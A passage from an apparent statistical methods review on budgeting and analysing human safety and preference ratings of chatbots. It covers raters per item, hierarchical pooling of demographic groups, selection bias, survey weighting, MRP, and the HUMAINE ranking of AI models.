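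One of their illustrations, which uses the toxicity fit and 2,500 ratings, shows how strong this effect is. With one rating on each of 2,500 comments, A had the higher accuracy in 86% of simulations. With 250 ratings on each of ten comments, it did so in only 23%, partly because ties are common with ten comments. By total variation distance, A did better in 86% of simulations with one rating per comment, about 77% with 10 or 25, and 87% with 250. The middle was the worst place to be, and single ratings did almost as well as panels of 250. (With one response per item, the two scores are equivalent, because each can only record whether the answers match.)

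### How far to trust the small budgets

The last column of the table is the main reason for caution. At 80 ratings per item, 500 ratings cover only six DICES conversations. They estimate the average "unsafe" share over all such conversations with a margin of error of about 12 points, compared with 4 points for single ratings on 500 conversations. Estimates for groups are also imprecise. Eighty raters in the DICES proportions would include about 18 Black raters, and their "unsafe" share on any one conversation would have a margin of error of 23 points. The simulated study succeeds because it only has to show that a model with 30% noise is worse than a perfect one.

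A result from one to eight items also depends heavily on the fitted distribution being right, and two of the fits are poor. The parameters for the first job question add up to about 1,470, which implies that the share choosing the most common answer, about 71%, varies by only about one percentage point from tweet to tweet. That is implausible for 2,000 different tweets. For the third question the total is over 13,000, so the tweets are practically identical in the model, which is why a single tweet could be enough. The model's overall shares for that question also have a total variation distance of about 0.5 from the real ones. The DICES and D3 fits are much better, with distances of 0.03 or less.

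Pandita and colleagues also looked for the $K$ that gives the narrowest confidence interval around the difference between A and B. For total variation distance, it was 5 for the toxicity data and 7 for DICES and D3, compared with 80 to 140 when chosen by p-value. With seven ratings per item on DICES, the interval is 0.063 wide around a difference of 0.075, so it excludes zero. About 70 conversations with seven ratings each would apparently have passed the significance test too, and a researcher who wants the result to hold for new conversations should prefer that design to six conversations with 80 ratings each.

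The size of $\epsilon$ matters even more than the split between items and raters. Researchers set it by hand, and two leading AI models may be much closer to each other than a perfect model is to one with 30% noise. In Homan and colleagues' results, halving $\epsilon$ multiplied the required ratings by 4 to 20. This steep rise is expected given the noise floor, since a small $\delta$ adds only about $\delta^2/2s$ to a model's distance. A budget for comparing models is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the $\epsilon$ it assumes. A developer could estimate a realistic value by comparing two existing models on a small set of items with many raters per item.

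The simulators also give each model as many responses per item as there are human ratings. Raising $K$ therefore reduces the noise in both the models' answers and the panel's, so part of the benefit comes from the models. In a real study, sampling a model 500 times costs far less than recruiting 500 people, and some models provide their probabilities directly. Taking many samples from the models would remove up to half of the chance variance in $s$ without more human ratings.

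Pandita and colleagues later resampled real ratings, which provides a partial check. The table compares the two methods at 30% noise, using the version that draws fresh raters for each item, so the difference doesn't come from tracking raters. Their score, mean absolute error, is a rescaled total variation distance.

| Data | Accuracy, fitted model | Accuracy, real ratings | Total variation, fitted model | Mean absolute error, real ratings |
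|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | 1,000 (K = 1) | 5,000 (K = 40) | 500 (K = 80) | 1,000 (K = 40) |
| D3 | 2,500 (K = 2) | 10,000 (K = 100) | 1,000 (K = 140) | 1,000 (K = 100) |
| Toxicity | 2,500 (K = 1) | 500 (K = 1) | 1,000 (K = 120) | 500 (K = 9) |

For DICES and D3, the two methods roughly agree when the metric is a distance between distributions. When the metric is accuracy, the later work needs four to five times as many ratings and no longer favors a $K$ near 1. For the toxicity data, the later budgets are smaller. The methods add noise to model B in different ways, which may explain much of the disagreement. The finding that accuracy needs few raters per item is therefore less certain than the finding that distances need many.

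No one has tested either method in the most direct way, by collecting new ratings in the recommended proportions and checking whether the comparison comes out as predicted. Pandita and colleagues say in *Forest vs Tree* that doing so was beyond their lab's budget, because this test would take several datasets with more ratings than the recommended design needs.

### Splitting the budget to describe each item

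When the aim is to estimate how each group would answer each item, the margin of error determines $K_g$, and the budget then determines the number of items. Suppose a study has 10,000 ratings and five groups. A margin of 10 points for each group on each item requires 97 raters per group, or 485 ratings per item, so the study can cover 20 items. A margin of 20 points requires only 25 raters per group, so the study can cover 80 items. With 1,000 ratings, it could cover only two items at a margin of 10 points, or eight at 20 points.

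Telling individual items apart is just as demanding. Roitero, La Barbera and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Crowd Workers Do I Need?*, calculated how many people must judge two documents to show that one is more relevant to a search than the other. For 80% power, their method amounts to

$$K=\frac{15.7\,\sigma_w^2}{D^2},$$

where $D$ is the smallest difference in average score that matters. This is the earlier formula for a gap between two groups, with documents in place of groups. They set $D$ to 0.05. On a yes-or-no scale, even if 95% of people agreed about each document, the formula would require about 300 judgments per document.

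Roitero and colleagues report that about half of the search topics in three of their four datasets had enough workers. Each document in those three datasets had only ten judgments, which would be far too few by the formula. They therefore appear to have counted everyone who worked on a topic, which could be several hundred people.

Their comparison of topics is more useful for planning. The number of workers needed depended strongly on the topic and on how relevant the documents were, but only slightly on the dataset. Topics that caused more disagreement needed more workers. The rating scale made little difference, so a pilot can use a simpler scale than the main study, but it needs to include the same kinds of items.

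## Pooling groups and items with hierarchical Bayesian models

Budgets like these run out quickly because each estimate uses only one group's answers to one item and ignores the information in the rest of the dataset. Suppose about 30% of raters call a typical conversation unsafe, and 7 of 10 raters call a new one unsafe. The new conversation is probably worse than average, but the true share of raters who would call it unsafe is probably below 70%, because a result that high is usually partly due to luck. Partial pooling corrects for that luck by an amount that depends on how much items really differ.

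### The simplest case

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior distribution, which describes what is plausible before anyone looks at an item's ratings, and combines it with the ratings to get a posterior distribution. For shares, the convenient prior is the Dirichlet, with one parameter $\alpha_j$ for each answer. If $A$ is the total of the parameters and $n_j$ of $K$ raters choose answer $j$, the estimated share is

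$$\frac{n_j+\alpha_j}{K+A}=\frac{K}{K+A}\cdot\frac{n_j}{K}+\frac{A}{K+A}\cdot\frac{\alpha_j}{A}.$$

The estimate is a weighted average of the panel's share and the prior mean. With $A=10$, a prior mean of 30% and 7 "unsafe" answers from 10 raters, each weight is one half and the estimate is 50%. Statisticians call this pull towards the prior mean shrinkage. The 95% interval is 29% to 71%, compared with a Wilson interval of 40% to 89%.

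The prior works like $A$ imaginary raters. Their number and answers come from data on other items, unlike the imaginary votes in Wilson's interval. *No Need to Sacrifice Data Quality for Quantity* (2024) applies the same model to crowd labels for images and points out that the posterior depends on both the number of responses and their shares, so six votes out of ten and 60 out of 100 give different degrees of certainty.

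### Learning the strength of the prior

An analyst can estimate the $\alpha_j$ by finding the values that make the answers to all the items most probable. For one item, that probability is proportional to

$$\frac{\Gamma(A)}{\Gamma(K+A)}\prod_j\frac{\Gamma(n_j+\alpha_j)}{\Gamma(\alpha_j)},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The calculation compares the spread of the items' shares with the spread that chance would produce. If the shares vary no more than chance predicts, the items are practically alike and $A$ is very large. The more they vary beyond that, the smaller $A$ becomes.

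For DICES, the parameters that Pandita and colleagues fitted add up to 8.83. These parameters imply that the true "unsafe" share has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across conversations. With 104 raters, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of only 4 or 5 points, so the conversations clearly differ.

A nine-person panel would get a weight of 9/17.83, or about half. If seven of the nine answer "unsafe" and two answer "safe", the estimates are 55% "unsafe", 40% "safe" and 5% "unsure". The small share for "unsure" keeps the KL divergence finite.

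The value of pooling follows from the variances. Without pooling, the average squared error over items is $\sigma_w^2/K$. With pooling, and with $\sigma_b^2=\sigma_w^2/A$ as the Dirichlet model implies, it is

$$\left(\frac{K}{K+A}\right)^2\frac{\sigma_w^2}{K}+\left(\frac{A}{K+A}\right)^2\frac{\sigma_w^2}{A}=\frac{\sigma_w^2}{K+A}.$$

Pooling therefore improves accuracy as much as adding $A$ raters per item. In DICES, nine raters with pooling are as accurate on average as 18 without it. Pooling is also equivalent to adding nine raters to a panel of 100, but that barely improves the panel's accuracy.

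Pooling improves estimates on average, but with nine raters it makes them worse for conversations whose true "unsafe" share is above about 60% or below about 12%. Under the fitted distribution, these make up one conversation in eight, and they are the ones on which opinion is most unusual.

A bad estimate of $A$ does more damage. For the first question about job-related tweets, the fitted $A$ is about 1,470, so five labels on a tweet would have a weight of only 0.3% and would barely affect the estimate for that tweet.

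### A test on held-back data

A tutorial for the statistics program Stan uses a classic baseball example, the results of 18 players in their first 45 times at bat in 1970, and holds back the rest of the season as a check. The early success rates run from 16% to 40%, which is barely more variation than chance would produce. The variance formula gives an $A$ of about 370, so each player's own record gets a weight of only 11%.

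Predicting each player's rate for the rest of the season from his own early rate gives a typical error of 6.9 points. Predicting the overall average for everyone (complete pooling) reduces the error to 4.0, and partial pooling reduces it to 3.8. But partial pooling makes the prediction worse for Roberto Clemente, who had the best start. His rate was 40% early and 35% later, and partial pooling predicts 28%.

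With so few players, the estimate of $A$ is very uncertain. Stan's tutorial therefore gives $A$ its own prior, so the posterior averages over many plausible values instead of relying on one.

The target of shrinkage also matters. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained some language models on ChaosNLI's full distributions of 100 labels and others on majority labels blended with an even split. Heavy blending reduced the KL divergence on the most disputed third of the test items from 0.167 to 0.143, but raised it on the clearest third from 0.121 to 0.265. Pulling every item towards the same point can't show which items divide people. A better prior mean depends on something known about the item, such as its topic or an expert's view of its severity.

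### A model with raters and groups

*Scruples* (2020), a collection of ethical judgments on real-life anecdotes, lists the main assumptions of the Dirichlet model: the ratings are independent, the true distributions roughly follow a Dirichlet, and the number of ratings an item gets is unrelated to the answers. The first assumption fails when the same people judge many items, and the model does not account for groups.

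A multilevel ordinal model includes both. It supposes that rater $r$ from group $g$ has an unobserved level of concern about item $i$,

$$y^*_{ri}=a_r+b_i+\gamma_g+\delta_{gi}+e_{ri}.$$

The rater answers "safe" if this level is below a threshold $t_1$, "unsafe" if it is above a higher threshold $t_2$, and "unsure" if it is between them. The rater effect $a_r$ and item effect $b_i$ mean the same as before. The group effect $\gamma_g$ is how far the group differs from the others on average, and $\delta_{gi}$ is the group's particular reaction to this item. The residual $e_{ri}$ has a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, which makes this a probit model.

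Raters, items and group-by-item reactions each have a standard deviation ($\sigma_a$, $\sigma_b$ and $\sigma_\delta$), which the analyst estimates from all the data. These standard deviations serve the same purpose as $A$. If groups rarely react differently to particular items, $\sigma_\delta$ is small and the estimates of $\delta_{gi}$ shrink almost to zero.

The share of group $g$ that would call item $i$ unsafe is then

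$$p_{ig}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{b_i+\gamma_g+\delta_{gi}-t_2}{\sqrt{1+\sigma_a^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the proportion of a normal curve below $x$. The square root averages over the strict and lenient members of the group. Leaving it out gives the probability for a rater of typical strictness, which is a different quantity. In the simplest model that Homan and colleagues fitted, 23% of raters would call an average conversation unsafe, but a typical rater would do so with a probability of only 17%.

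| Effects in the model | What it can estimate |
|---|---|
| Raters and items | The whole panel's distribution on each item |
| Also groups ($\gamma_g$) | Each group's average level, with the same shift on every item |
| Also interactions, such as race with gender | Average levels for intersections |
| Also groups by items ($\delta_{gi}$) | Each group's distribution on a particular item |

Only the last row gives the $p_{ig}$ that a study of single items needs. An interaction between group and item severity lets the gap between groups grow with severity, but it gives the same gap for all equally severe conversations.

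Maurer and colleagues found several interactions of this kind between raters' traits and the wording of comments. In one dataset, for example, hateful words raised offensiveness scores more among older raters than among younger ones. Such patterns can help predict $\delta_{gi}$ for items that few members of a group have judged.

In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) include a component for how each annotator relates to each item. Separating that reaction from momentary inconsistency requires the same person to rate the same item more than once. A group's response distribution includes both, so a study that only estimates the share of a group that gives each response doesn't need to separate them.

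A model with common thresholds also assumes that everyone uses the scale in the same way. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* that some raters use only the ends of a scale and others cluster around a few scores, so simple additive corrections can fail. If one group chooses "unsure" more readily than another, common thresholds will misstate both groups' distributions. Giving each group its own thresholds solves this but adds more quantities to estimate.

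### What Homan and colleagues fitted

Homan and colleagues' 2023 study is the fullest application of these models to chatbot safety. It covers 252 raters, 1,340 conversations and 101,286 conversation-rater pairs. Two rounds of rating, with 96 raters each, covered the same 990 conversations. A third used the 350 conversations and 104 raters described earlier. Experts had labeled the severity of 656 conversations, from benign to extreme.

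The text mentions seven models, but the results list eight. All of them include rater and conversation effects. The predictive score is the sum of the log probabilities a model gives to each rating when that rating is left out of the fit, so a score closer to zero is better.

| Conversations | Other terms | Variance explained | Predictive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | None | 0.588 | −56,412 |
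| All | Race, gender, age, education, round | 0.604 | −47,374 |
| All | The same, plus interactions with race | 0.604 | −47,349 |
| With severity labels | None | 0.545 | −35,303 |
| With severity labels | Race, gender, age, education, severity | 0.550 | −26,554 |
| With severity labels | The same, with the effect of severity varying by rater | 0.552 | −26,514 |
| With severity labels | Demographics and severity, plus interactions with race | 0.552 | −26,548 |
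| With severity labels | Interactions, with the effect of severity varying by rater | 0.556 | −26,510 |

Adding demographics and rating round raises the explained variance only from 0.588 to 0.604. They account for 0.281 by themselves, but the first model had already attributed most of that variance to individual raters and conversations.

The large jump in predictive score between the first and second rows is probably an artifact. Forty-four raters had not reported their race, and a model that includes race would normally drop them, so its score would sum over fewer ratings. The other comparisons are more informative. Interactions with race improve the score by 25 points for all conversations and by 4 to 6 points for those with severity labels. Letting the effect of severity vary by rater improves it by nearly 40 points.

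Homan and colleagues give no standard errors for these differences. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) fitted a similar model to ratings of how well evaluations cover AI's social impacts, and does report them. Adding item effects to rater effects improved the score by 88 points, with a standard error of 10, which clearly favors the larger model.

Leaving out one rating at a time is also an easy test. The fit still includes hundreds of other ratings by the same person, so race and age add little to the predictions. To find out how well demographics predict new people's answers, an analyst would have to leave out whole raters.

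**Age.** Older raters chose "unsafe" less often in Homan and colleagues' study. The paper's results section links greater age to fewer "safe" ratings, but a figure caption reports that "unsafe" ratings decrease with age, and the coefficient table supports the caption. The models code "safe" as 0 and "unsafe" as 2, and the age coefficient is −0.43, with an interval from −0.60 to −0.26. In the model without interactions, if 40% of Generation Z would call a conversation unsafe, about 25% of people in Generation X or older would do so. The difference was reversed for the lynching-tree conversation (55% of Generation Z and 67% of the older group), so a group's average tendency can be wrong for a single item.

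**Race.** In the same model, the coefficient for Black raters relative to White raters is 0.13. (The paper reports this as an "odds ratio" of 1.14, but exponentiating a probit coefficient does not give an odds ratio. The 2.6 reported for the small "other" group has the same problem.) A coefficient of 0.13 means a gap of at most 4 points on any conversation, or at most 16 points if the coefficient is at the top of its interval. The raw gap on the lynching-tree conversation was 34 points. Homan and colleagues describe a term that would let the effect of race vary by conversation, but none of the eight models includes it, so the models can estimate how groups differ on average but not what a group thinks of a particular conversation.

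The model estimates that the ten Indigenous raters' chance of giving an "unsafe" verdict rises from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, while White raters' chance rises by only 11 points. Letting the effect of severity vary by rater widens the interval for this difference from 1.08–1.48 to 1.03–1.53 on the paper's exponentiated scale, where 1 means no difference. The wider interval is better because it accounts for the group having only ten raters, who may each respond to severity differently.

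The model is hierarchical but hardly pools the groups. It shrinks the effects of raters and conversations, estimating their spread from the data, but gives each demographic coefficient a wide, fixed prior. For combinations that apparently had no raters, the interval runs from about 0.04 to 25 on the exponentiated scale. Pooling the groups would mean treating their effects as draws from a common distribution too.

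A model needs rater effects even if it doesn't pool groups. Maurer and colleagues refitted an earlier analysis of offensiveness ratings from 262 people, first with only item effects and then with rater effects as well. Adding rater effects barely changed the coefficients, but their standard errors more than tripled, and no demographic effect remained significant. For raters aged 25 to 29, the estimate stayed at −0.30 while its standard error rose from 0.04 to 0.16.

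### Planning the number of raters

The saving from pooling depends on how much groups really differ, so no fixed table can give the right panel size. Researchers can find it by simulation:

1. Choose plausible values for the thresholds and the standard deviations, preferably from a pilot.
2. Draw true effects for imaginary raters, items and groups, and calculate each group's true share on each item.
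3. Simulate the ratings, with the planned number of raters and the planned assignment of raters to items.
4. Fit the model that the study will use.
5. Record the width of each 95% interval and whether it contains the true share (its coverage).
6. Repeat many times, and choose the smallest panel with narrow enough intervals and coverage near 95% in every group.

With 500 independent intervals, the estimate of coverage has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. The values in the first step are guesses, so drawing them from a range is safer than fixing them. The main obstacle is computing time. Maurer and colleagues' models, which had hundreds of predictors, took 4 to 12 days each, so a planner may have to simulate a smaller model or use an approximation.

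An approximation is enough to show the size of the saving. Suppose five groups with $K_g$ raters each judge one item on which opinion is fairly evenly divided. The groups' true shares vary around a common average with standard deviation $\tau$, which the researcher knows from many other items. The pooled estimate gives the group's own share a weight of

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+0.25/K_g}$$

and the average of the five groups the remaining weight. The table gives the number of raters each group needs, allowing for the error in that average.

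| Spread between groups (τ) | Raters per group for ±15 points | Raters per group for ±10 points |
|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 43 | 97 |
| 20 points | 38 | 92 |
| 10 points | 26 | 78 |
| 5 points | 13 | 42 |

If the groups typically differ by 10 points and the target margin is 15 points, pooling reduces the panel from 215 raters to 130, so a budget of 10,000 ratings would cover 76 items instead of 46. If the groups typically differ by 20 points, pooling saves only about five raters per group, because the other groups' answers are a poor guide to what each group prefers.

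Checking the coverage of the intervals matters as much as checking their width. Suppose a study uses 26 raters per group, and on one item 70% of one group would answer "unsafe", compared with 40% of the other four groups. The pooled estimate for that one group will average about 58%, and its interval will contain the true share only about 70% of the time. Coverage over all five groups will still be about 92%, so a planner who records only the overall figure could easily miss the low coverage in that group.

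### Can pooling hide a minority?

That example illustrates the main objection to pooling in studies of disagreement. A small group has few raters, so pooling shrinks its estimates the most, towards an average based largely on other people's answers. Researchers who collect ratings by group because majority labels hide minority opinion could therefore hide it again by pooling.

Pooling assumes exchangeability, which means that before seeing the data, the analyst has no reason to expect one group to differ more than another. R-universe's *Hierarchical Bayesian Model for Binary Responses* illustrates this with a trial of one drug in several subtypes of sarcoma, a cancer. The model treats the drug's effects in these subtypes as different but related, so a good result in one raises the expected effect in the others. If the drug fails in one rare subtype but works in the others, the model will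 overestimate its effect in the rare one. An analyst has reason to expect Black Americans to rate a conversation about lynching differently from other groups, and a model that treats all groups as exchangeable ignores this.

Sometimes, though, shrinkage is correct because the gap it removes was not real. On the lynching-tree conversation, it would cut the gap between Black and White raters from 34 points to about 17 with a spread of 10 points, or to 27 with a spread of 20. Some reduction is right because someone picked this conversation as an illustration, but the data on this one conversation can't determine which spread is correct.

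Homan and colleagues' result on education shows the same dilemma. They highlight that Indigenous raters with a high school education or less were 3.12 times as likely as White raters to report unsafe content, with an interval from 0.79 to 15.71. The models include the same interaction between race and education for six other racial groups. The seven estimates vary less than we would expect from their standard errors alone, so a model that pooled them would shrink the Indigenous result almost to the common average. The finding is probably noise, but if education does matter more among Indigenous raters, ten people are too few to show it, and the pooled model would hide the effect.

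Analysts have several ways to reduce the danger:

- **A separate spread for each group.** If a group's reactions differ from the average more than other groups' do, its own $\sigma_\delta$ will be larger and its estimates will shrink less. In the planning example, a spread of 20 points for the unusual group would raise its average estimate from 58% to about 65%. The method needs many items, and it helps most when the group differs on many of them. Black raters in DICES appear to differ sharply on a few conversations and little on the rest, which would give them a small spread and strong shrinkage where it does most harm.
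- **Heavy-tailed priors.** A normal curve makes very large differences almost impossible. Student's t distribution and the horseshoe prior, which Maurer and colleagues used, allow a few large ones, so that clear exceptions escape most of the shrinkage. They have to be clear, however. With five raters from a group, a 30-point difference is only about 1.5 standard errors, and the horseshoe pushes uncertain effects strongly towards zero.
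- **Checks on held-back ratings.** An analyst can hide some of a group's raters, fit the model to the rest and compare its predictions with the hidden answers. The comparison has to be separate for each group, since large groups dominate an overall score. Baseball shows why: pooling improved the predictions as a whole and still misjudged Clemente. For a small group the check is weak on any one item, because 13 hidden raters have a margin of error of 27 points, but averaging over many items can reveal a consistent bias.
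- **Unpooled estimates alongside the pooled ones.** Readers can then see how far the model moved each group, and how many raters stand behind the original figure. This costs nothing, though it leaves readers with two numbers and no rule for choosing between them.

The last of these should be routine, and a large difference between the pooled and unpooled estimates is a good reason to recruit more raters from that group. With only three raters, the unpooled estimate is too noisy to use and the pooled one mostly reflects other people's opinions, and no choice of prior can make up for the missing raters.

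## From the panel to the population

Every margin of error so far assumes that the panel is a random sample of the group it represents. In practice, raters are volunteers who joined a crowdsourcing site, noticed the task and decided that the pay was worth their time. They may judge chatbots differently from people of the same age and race who would never volunteer. The resulting error, called selection bias, does not shrink as the panel grows.

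### More raters, same bias

Suppose 40% of a population would call a reply unsafe, and these people are one and a half times as likely as everyone else to volunteer as raters. On average, half of the panel will then answer "unsafe", whatever its size.

| Raters | Average estimate | Margin of error | Chance that the 95% interval contains 40% | Random sample with the same typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
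| 25 | 50% | ±19.6 points | 83% | 12 |
| 100 | 50% | ±9.8 | 48% | 19 |
| 400 | 50% | ±4.9 | 2% | 23 |
| 10,000 | 50% | ±1.0 | practically none | 24 |

Ten thousand volunteers estimate a group's preference only as accurately as 24 people picked at random. The panel of 25 has the same bias, but its interval is wide enough that it usually still contains the true share.

*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compares three surveys with official vaccination counts, which it uses as the correct values. By May 2021, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated the share of US adults who had received a first COVID-19 vaccine dose by 17 percentage points. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, with about 75,000 responses per round, was 14 points too high. A panel of about 1,000 people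 that the polling firm Ipsos recruited by mail from a list of addresses was about 4 points off, and its 95% intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

Bradley and colleagues split the error of a survey into three factors:

$$\text{error}=\rho\,\sqrt{\frac{M-n}{n}}\;\sigma.$$

Here $M$ is the size of the population, $n$ is the number of respondents, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the answers, and $\rho$ is the correlation between whether a person responds and what that person would answer. With about 255 million adults and 250,000 responses, the square root is about 32, so a correlation of 0.01 produces an error of about 16 percentage points when the population is evenly split between two answers. Nobody can estimate this correlation from the responses alone, because it also depends on the people who did not respond.

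Demographic weighting did not solve the problem either. The Household Pulse survey weighted its respondents by education, race, age, sex and state, but its estimate was still 14 points off.

A biased panel can be good enough for comparisons. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to Bradley and colleagues, defends the Facebook survey as a way to track trends. A rater panel that is too strict may still rank two chatbots correctly if it is equally strict with both. But the bias has to stay constant, and in the Facebook survey it grew from a few points in January to 17 in May. In March, the survey's ranking of states by vaccination rate hardly matched the official one (a rank correlation of 0.31), but by May it matched much better (0.78).

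### Quotas, weights and their price

Researchers can correct imbalances they know about by setting quotas before they recruit or by weighting the answers afterwards. If group $g$ makes up a share $w_g$ of the population and $s_g$ of the panel, each of its raters gets the weight $w_g/s_g$. Unequal weights reduce precision, and the survey statistician Leslie Kish's design effect measures the loss. *weightflow* (2026), which describes a software package for survey weighting, gives the formula for any weights $v_r$ on $K$ raters. Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, give the version for groups:

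$$\text{design effect}=\frac{K\sum_r v_r^2}{\left(\sum_r v_r\right)^2}=\sum_g\frac{w_g^2}{s_g}.$$

Weighting the 104 DICES raters of the lynching-tree conversation to a population that is 70% White, 10% Black and 20% everyone else raises the margin of error at a 50% share from 9.6 points to 14.1. The panel has 25 White raters, 23 Black raters and 56 others, so their weights are 2.91, 0.45 and 0.37. The design effect is 2.04 + 0.05 + 0.07 = 2.16, and the effective sample size is 104 / 2.16, or 48.

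Nearly all of the loss comes from the White raters, who are 24% of the panel but represent 70% of the population. Hadfield and Konya stress that having too few raters from a group is worse than having too many, because a surplus wastes some of the group's answers, while a shortage makes the whole estimate depend on a handful of people. Weighting cannot correct for a group that has no raters.

*balance* (2023), which describes another weighting package, notes that Kish's formula assumes the weights are unrelated to the answers. In this example they are related, because the White raters have the largest weights and the lowest "unsafe" share. Adding up each group's own variance gives a margin of 13.5 points, which is close enough to the formula's result that the formula can be used for planning.

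In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) apply the same weights to training data by copying labels. In their simulation, half of the population is more inclined than the other half to find tweets offensive, but each tweet has only three labels from the first half and six from the second. Copying the three labels once gives each half six. Language models trained on the copied labels predicted the share of people who would find a tweet offensive about as well as models trained on a balanced pool. For hate speech, which was rarer, copying brought no improvement on the full set of tweets. The copies also add no new opinions. By Kish's formula, the 12 labels carry only as much information as eight equally weighted ones, so an analyst who counts 12 will report too narrow a margin of error.

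Weighting by several characteristics at once soon leaves too few raters for each combination. Hadfield and Konya examined Global Dialogues, a survey of attitudes to AI with about 1,000 respondents per round in 50 to 70 countries. Its gender balance matched the world's almost perfectly, but for combinations of country, gender and age, the total variation distance between the sample and the world averaged 0.66. Even an ideal sample of 1,000 would have a distance of about 0.21, because there are 2,699 combinations.

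### Multilevel regression and poststratification

Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) uses a model to estimate opinion in combinations with few or no raters. It has two steps:

1. Fit a multilevel model that predicts people's answers from their characteristics, and use it to estimate the share $y_c$ that would answer "unsafe" in every cell $c$, such as Black women over 60 with a college degree. Partial pooling keeps the estimates for small cells stable.
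2. Multiply each estimate by the cell's share of the population, $\pi_c$, and add up the results: $\theta=\sum_c \pi_c\,y_c$.

Trangucci, Ali and colleagues (2018), in *Voting patterns in 2016*, did this with polls of 56,946 people before the 2016 US presidential election. They divided voters by state, ethnicity, gender, marital status, age and education. These categories combine into 24,000 cells (the paper reports 33,561, which doesn't match the categories it lists), so an average cell had about two respondents. The model included effects for pairs of characteristics and for a few triples, such as state, education and age. Census data supplied the number of people in each cell.

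The method assumes that selection is random within each cell. It can correct for a panel with too few older Black women, but not for a difference between the older Black women who rate chatbots for money and those who don't. Election researchers can check their estimates against the vote, and Trangucci and colleagues adjusted theirs to match each state's actual result. There is no official count of how many people would find a chatbot's reply unsafe. The best available substitute is to ask raters a few questions from a high-quality national survey and see whether their weighted answers match the survey's results.

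### When the population table is missing

The second step of MRP needs a table with the population of every cell, and often nobody publishes one. Privacy rules limit how finely statistical offices can break down data for small areas, and censuses rarely record strong predictors of opinion such as party. Researchers usually fill the gap with an assumption. They may treat the characteristics as independent, or they may use raking, which rescales a survey's own cross-table until its totals match the official ones.

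In *Bounding MrP* (October 2026), Marbach instead calculates the lowest and highest estimates that any table matching the known totals could give. Suppose half of a population is under 45 and 30% has a degree, but nobody knows how many people are both. A model predicts that 60% of young graduates, 40% of other young people, 50% of older graduates and 30% of other older people would answer "unsafe". A degree adds 20 points to the prediction in both age groups, so the population estimate is 41% however age and education overlap.

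If the prediction for young graduates is 80% instead, the estimate depends on the fraction $x$ of the population who are young graduates. It is 41% plus $20x$ points, and $x$ can be anything from 0 to 0.3, so the estimate lies between 41% and 47%. If being young and being a graduate are independent, the estimate is 44%.

With many cells, a standard optimization method called linear programming finds the two extremes. Marbach tried it on four Swiss referendums in 26 cantons, using a joint table of age, gender and education and separate totals for party support. The bounds were 1.6 percentage points wide on average. Adding interactions between party and the other characteristics to the model widened them to 4.6 points. In three of the four referendums, even the worst estimates within the narrower bounds had a lower average squared error, measured against the actual votes, than estimates from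 standard MRP without party in the population table.

In a rater study, missing tables therefore do little harm when group effects roughly add up, and more when people in particular combinations of groups have preferences that the separate group effects don't predict. The bounds cover only the uncertainty about the table, not sampling error or any selection bias. Marbach warns against treating the midpoint of the bounds as a best guess.

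### HUMAINE

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) used poststratification to rank 28 AI models by human preference. The project, HUMAINE, recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom through Prolific, a company that supplies paid research participants. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns. The participant then picked the better model or declared a tie on four specific qualities and overall.

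Petrova and colleagues recruited from 22 strata in the US and the UK: three age bands and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political affiliations in the US and five in the UK. The strata overlap, so a young Hispanic Democrat belongs to three of them. Each stratum has between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons.

Their statistical model gives each AI model $i$ a general skill $\theta_i$ and adjusts it for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics. The advantage of model $i$ over model $j$ is

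$$\eta=(\theta_i-\theta_j)+\frac{1}{\sqrt3}\left(\Delta_i-\Delta_j\right),\qquad \Delta_i=u_i^{\text{age}}+u_i^{\text{ethnicity}}+u_i^{\text{politics}},$$

and the probabilities of a win, a tie and a loss for $i$ are

$$\frac{e^{\eta}}{Z},\qquad \frac{\nu}{Z},\qquad \frac{e^{-\eta}}{Z},\qquad Z=e^{\eta}+e^{-\eta}+\nu.$$

The parameter $\nu$ determines how common ties are. If $\nu$ is 0.22 and the models are evenly matched, the probabilities of a win, a tie and a loss are 45%, 10% and 45%. An advantage of 0.2 changes them to 54%, 10% and 36%.

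The size of the adjustments for each characteristic depends on a standard deviation $\tau$, which the analysis estimates from the data. Its prior has a mean of 1/12. At that value, belonging to a particular age group would typically change the win probability between two evenly matched models by about 3 percentage points. The prior gives a 5% chance that the typical effect is at least three times as large. It therefore fairly strongly favors small differences between groups, although enough data can outweigh it.

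To get a population ranking, Petrova and colleagues average each model's adjustments using the population shares of the age, ethnic and political groups. Because the adjustments add up, the average skill requires only the separate totals, as in the first version of the graduate example. They calculate win probabilities from the average skill, which is not quite the same as averaging the probabilities over people, but the difference is slight when the adjustments are small. They describe the weights as census data, but neither country's census asks about politics, so the political weights must come from somewhere else.

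Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium, for example, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it fell from second to tenth.

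### How much of the rank shifts is noise?

Ranks move by chance even when groups have identical tastes. A stratum with 2,200 comparisons has about 157 for each of the 28 models, so a model's win rate in that stratum has a standard error of nearly 4 points. If the true win rates were evenly spread from 30% to 70%, neighboring models would be 1.5 points apart, and ranking each stratum separately would move a model by about two places on average through noise alone.

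The published shifts appear to come from the pooled analysis, which removes much of this noise. That would explain how the shifts for ethnicity and politics can be smaller than two places. But Petrova and colleagues give no intervals for the shifts, so readers can't tell whether 1.3 and 1.5 places are more than identical groups would differ by chance.

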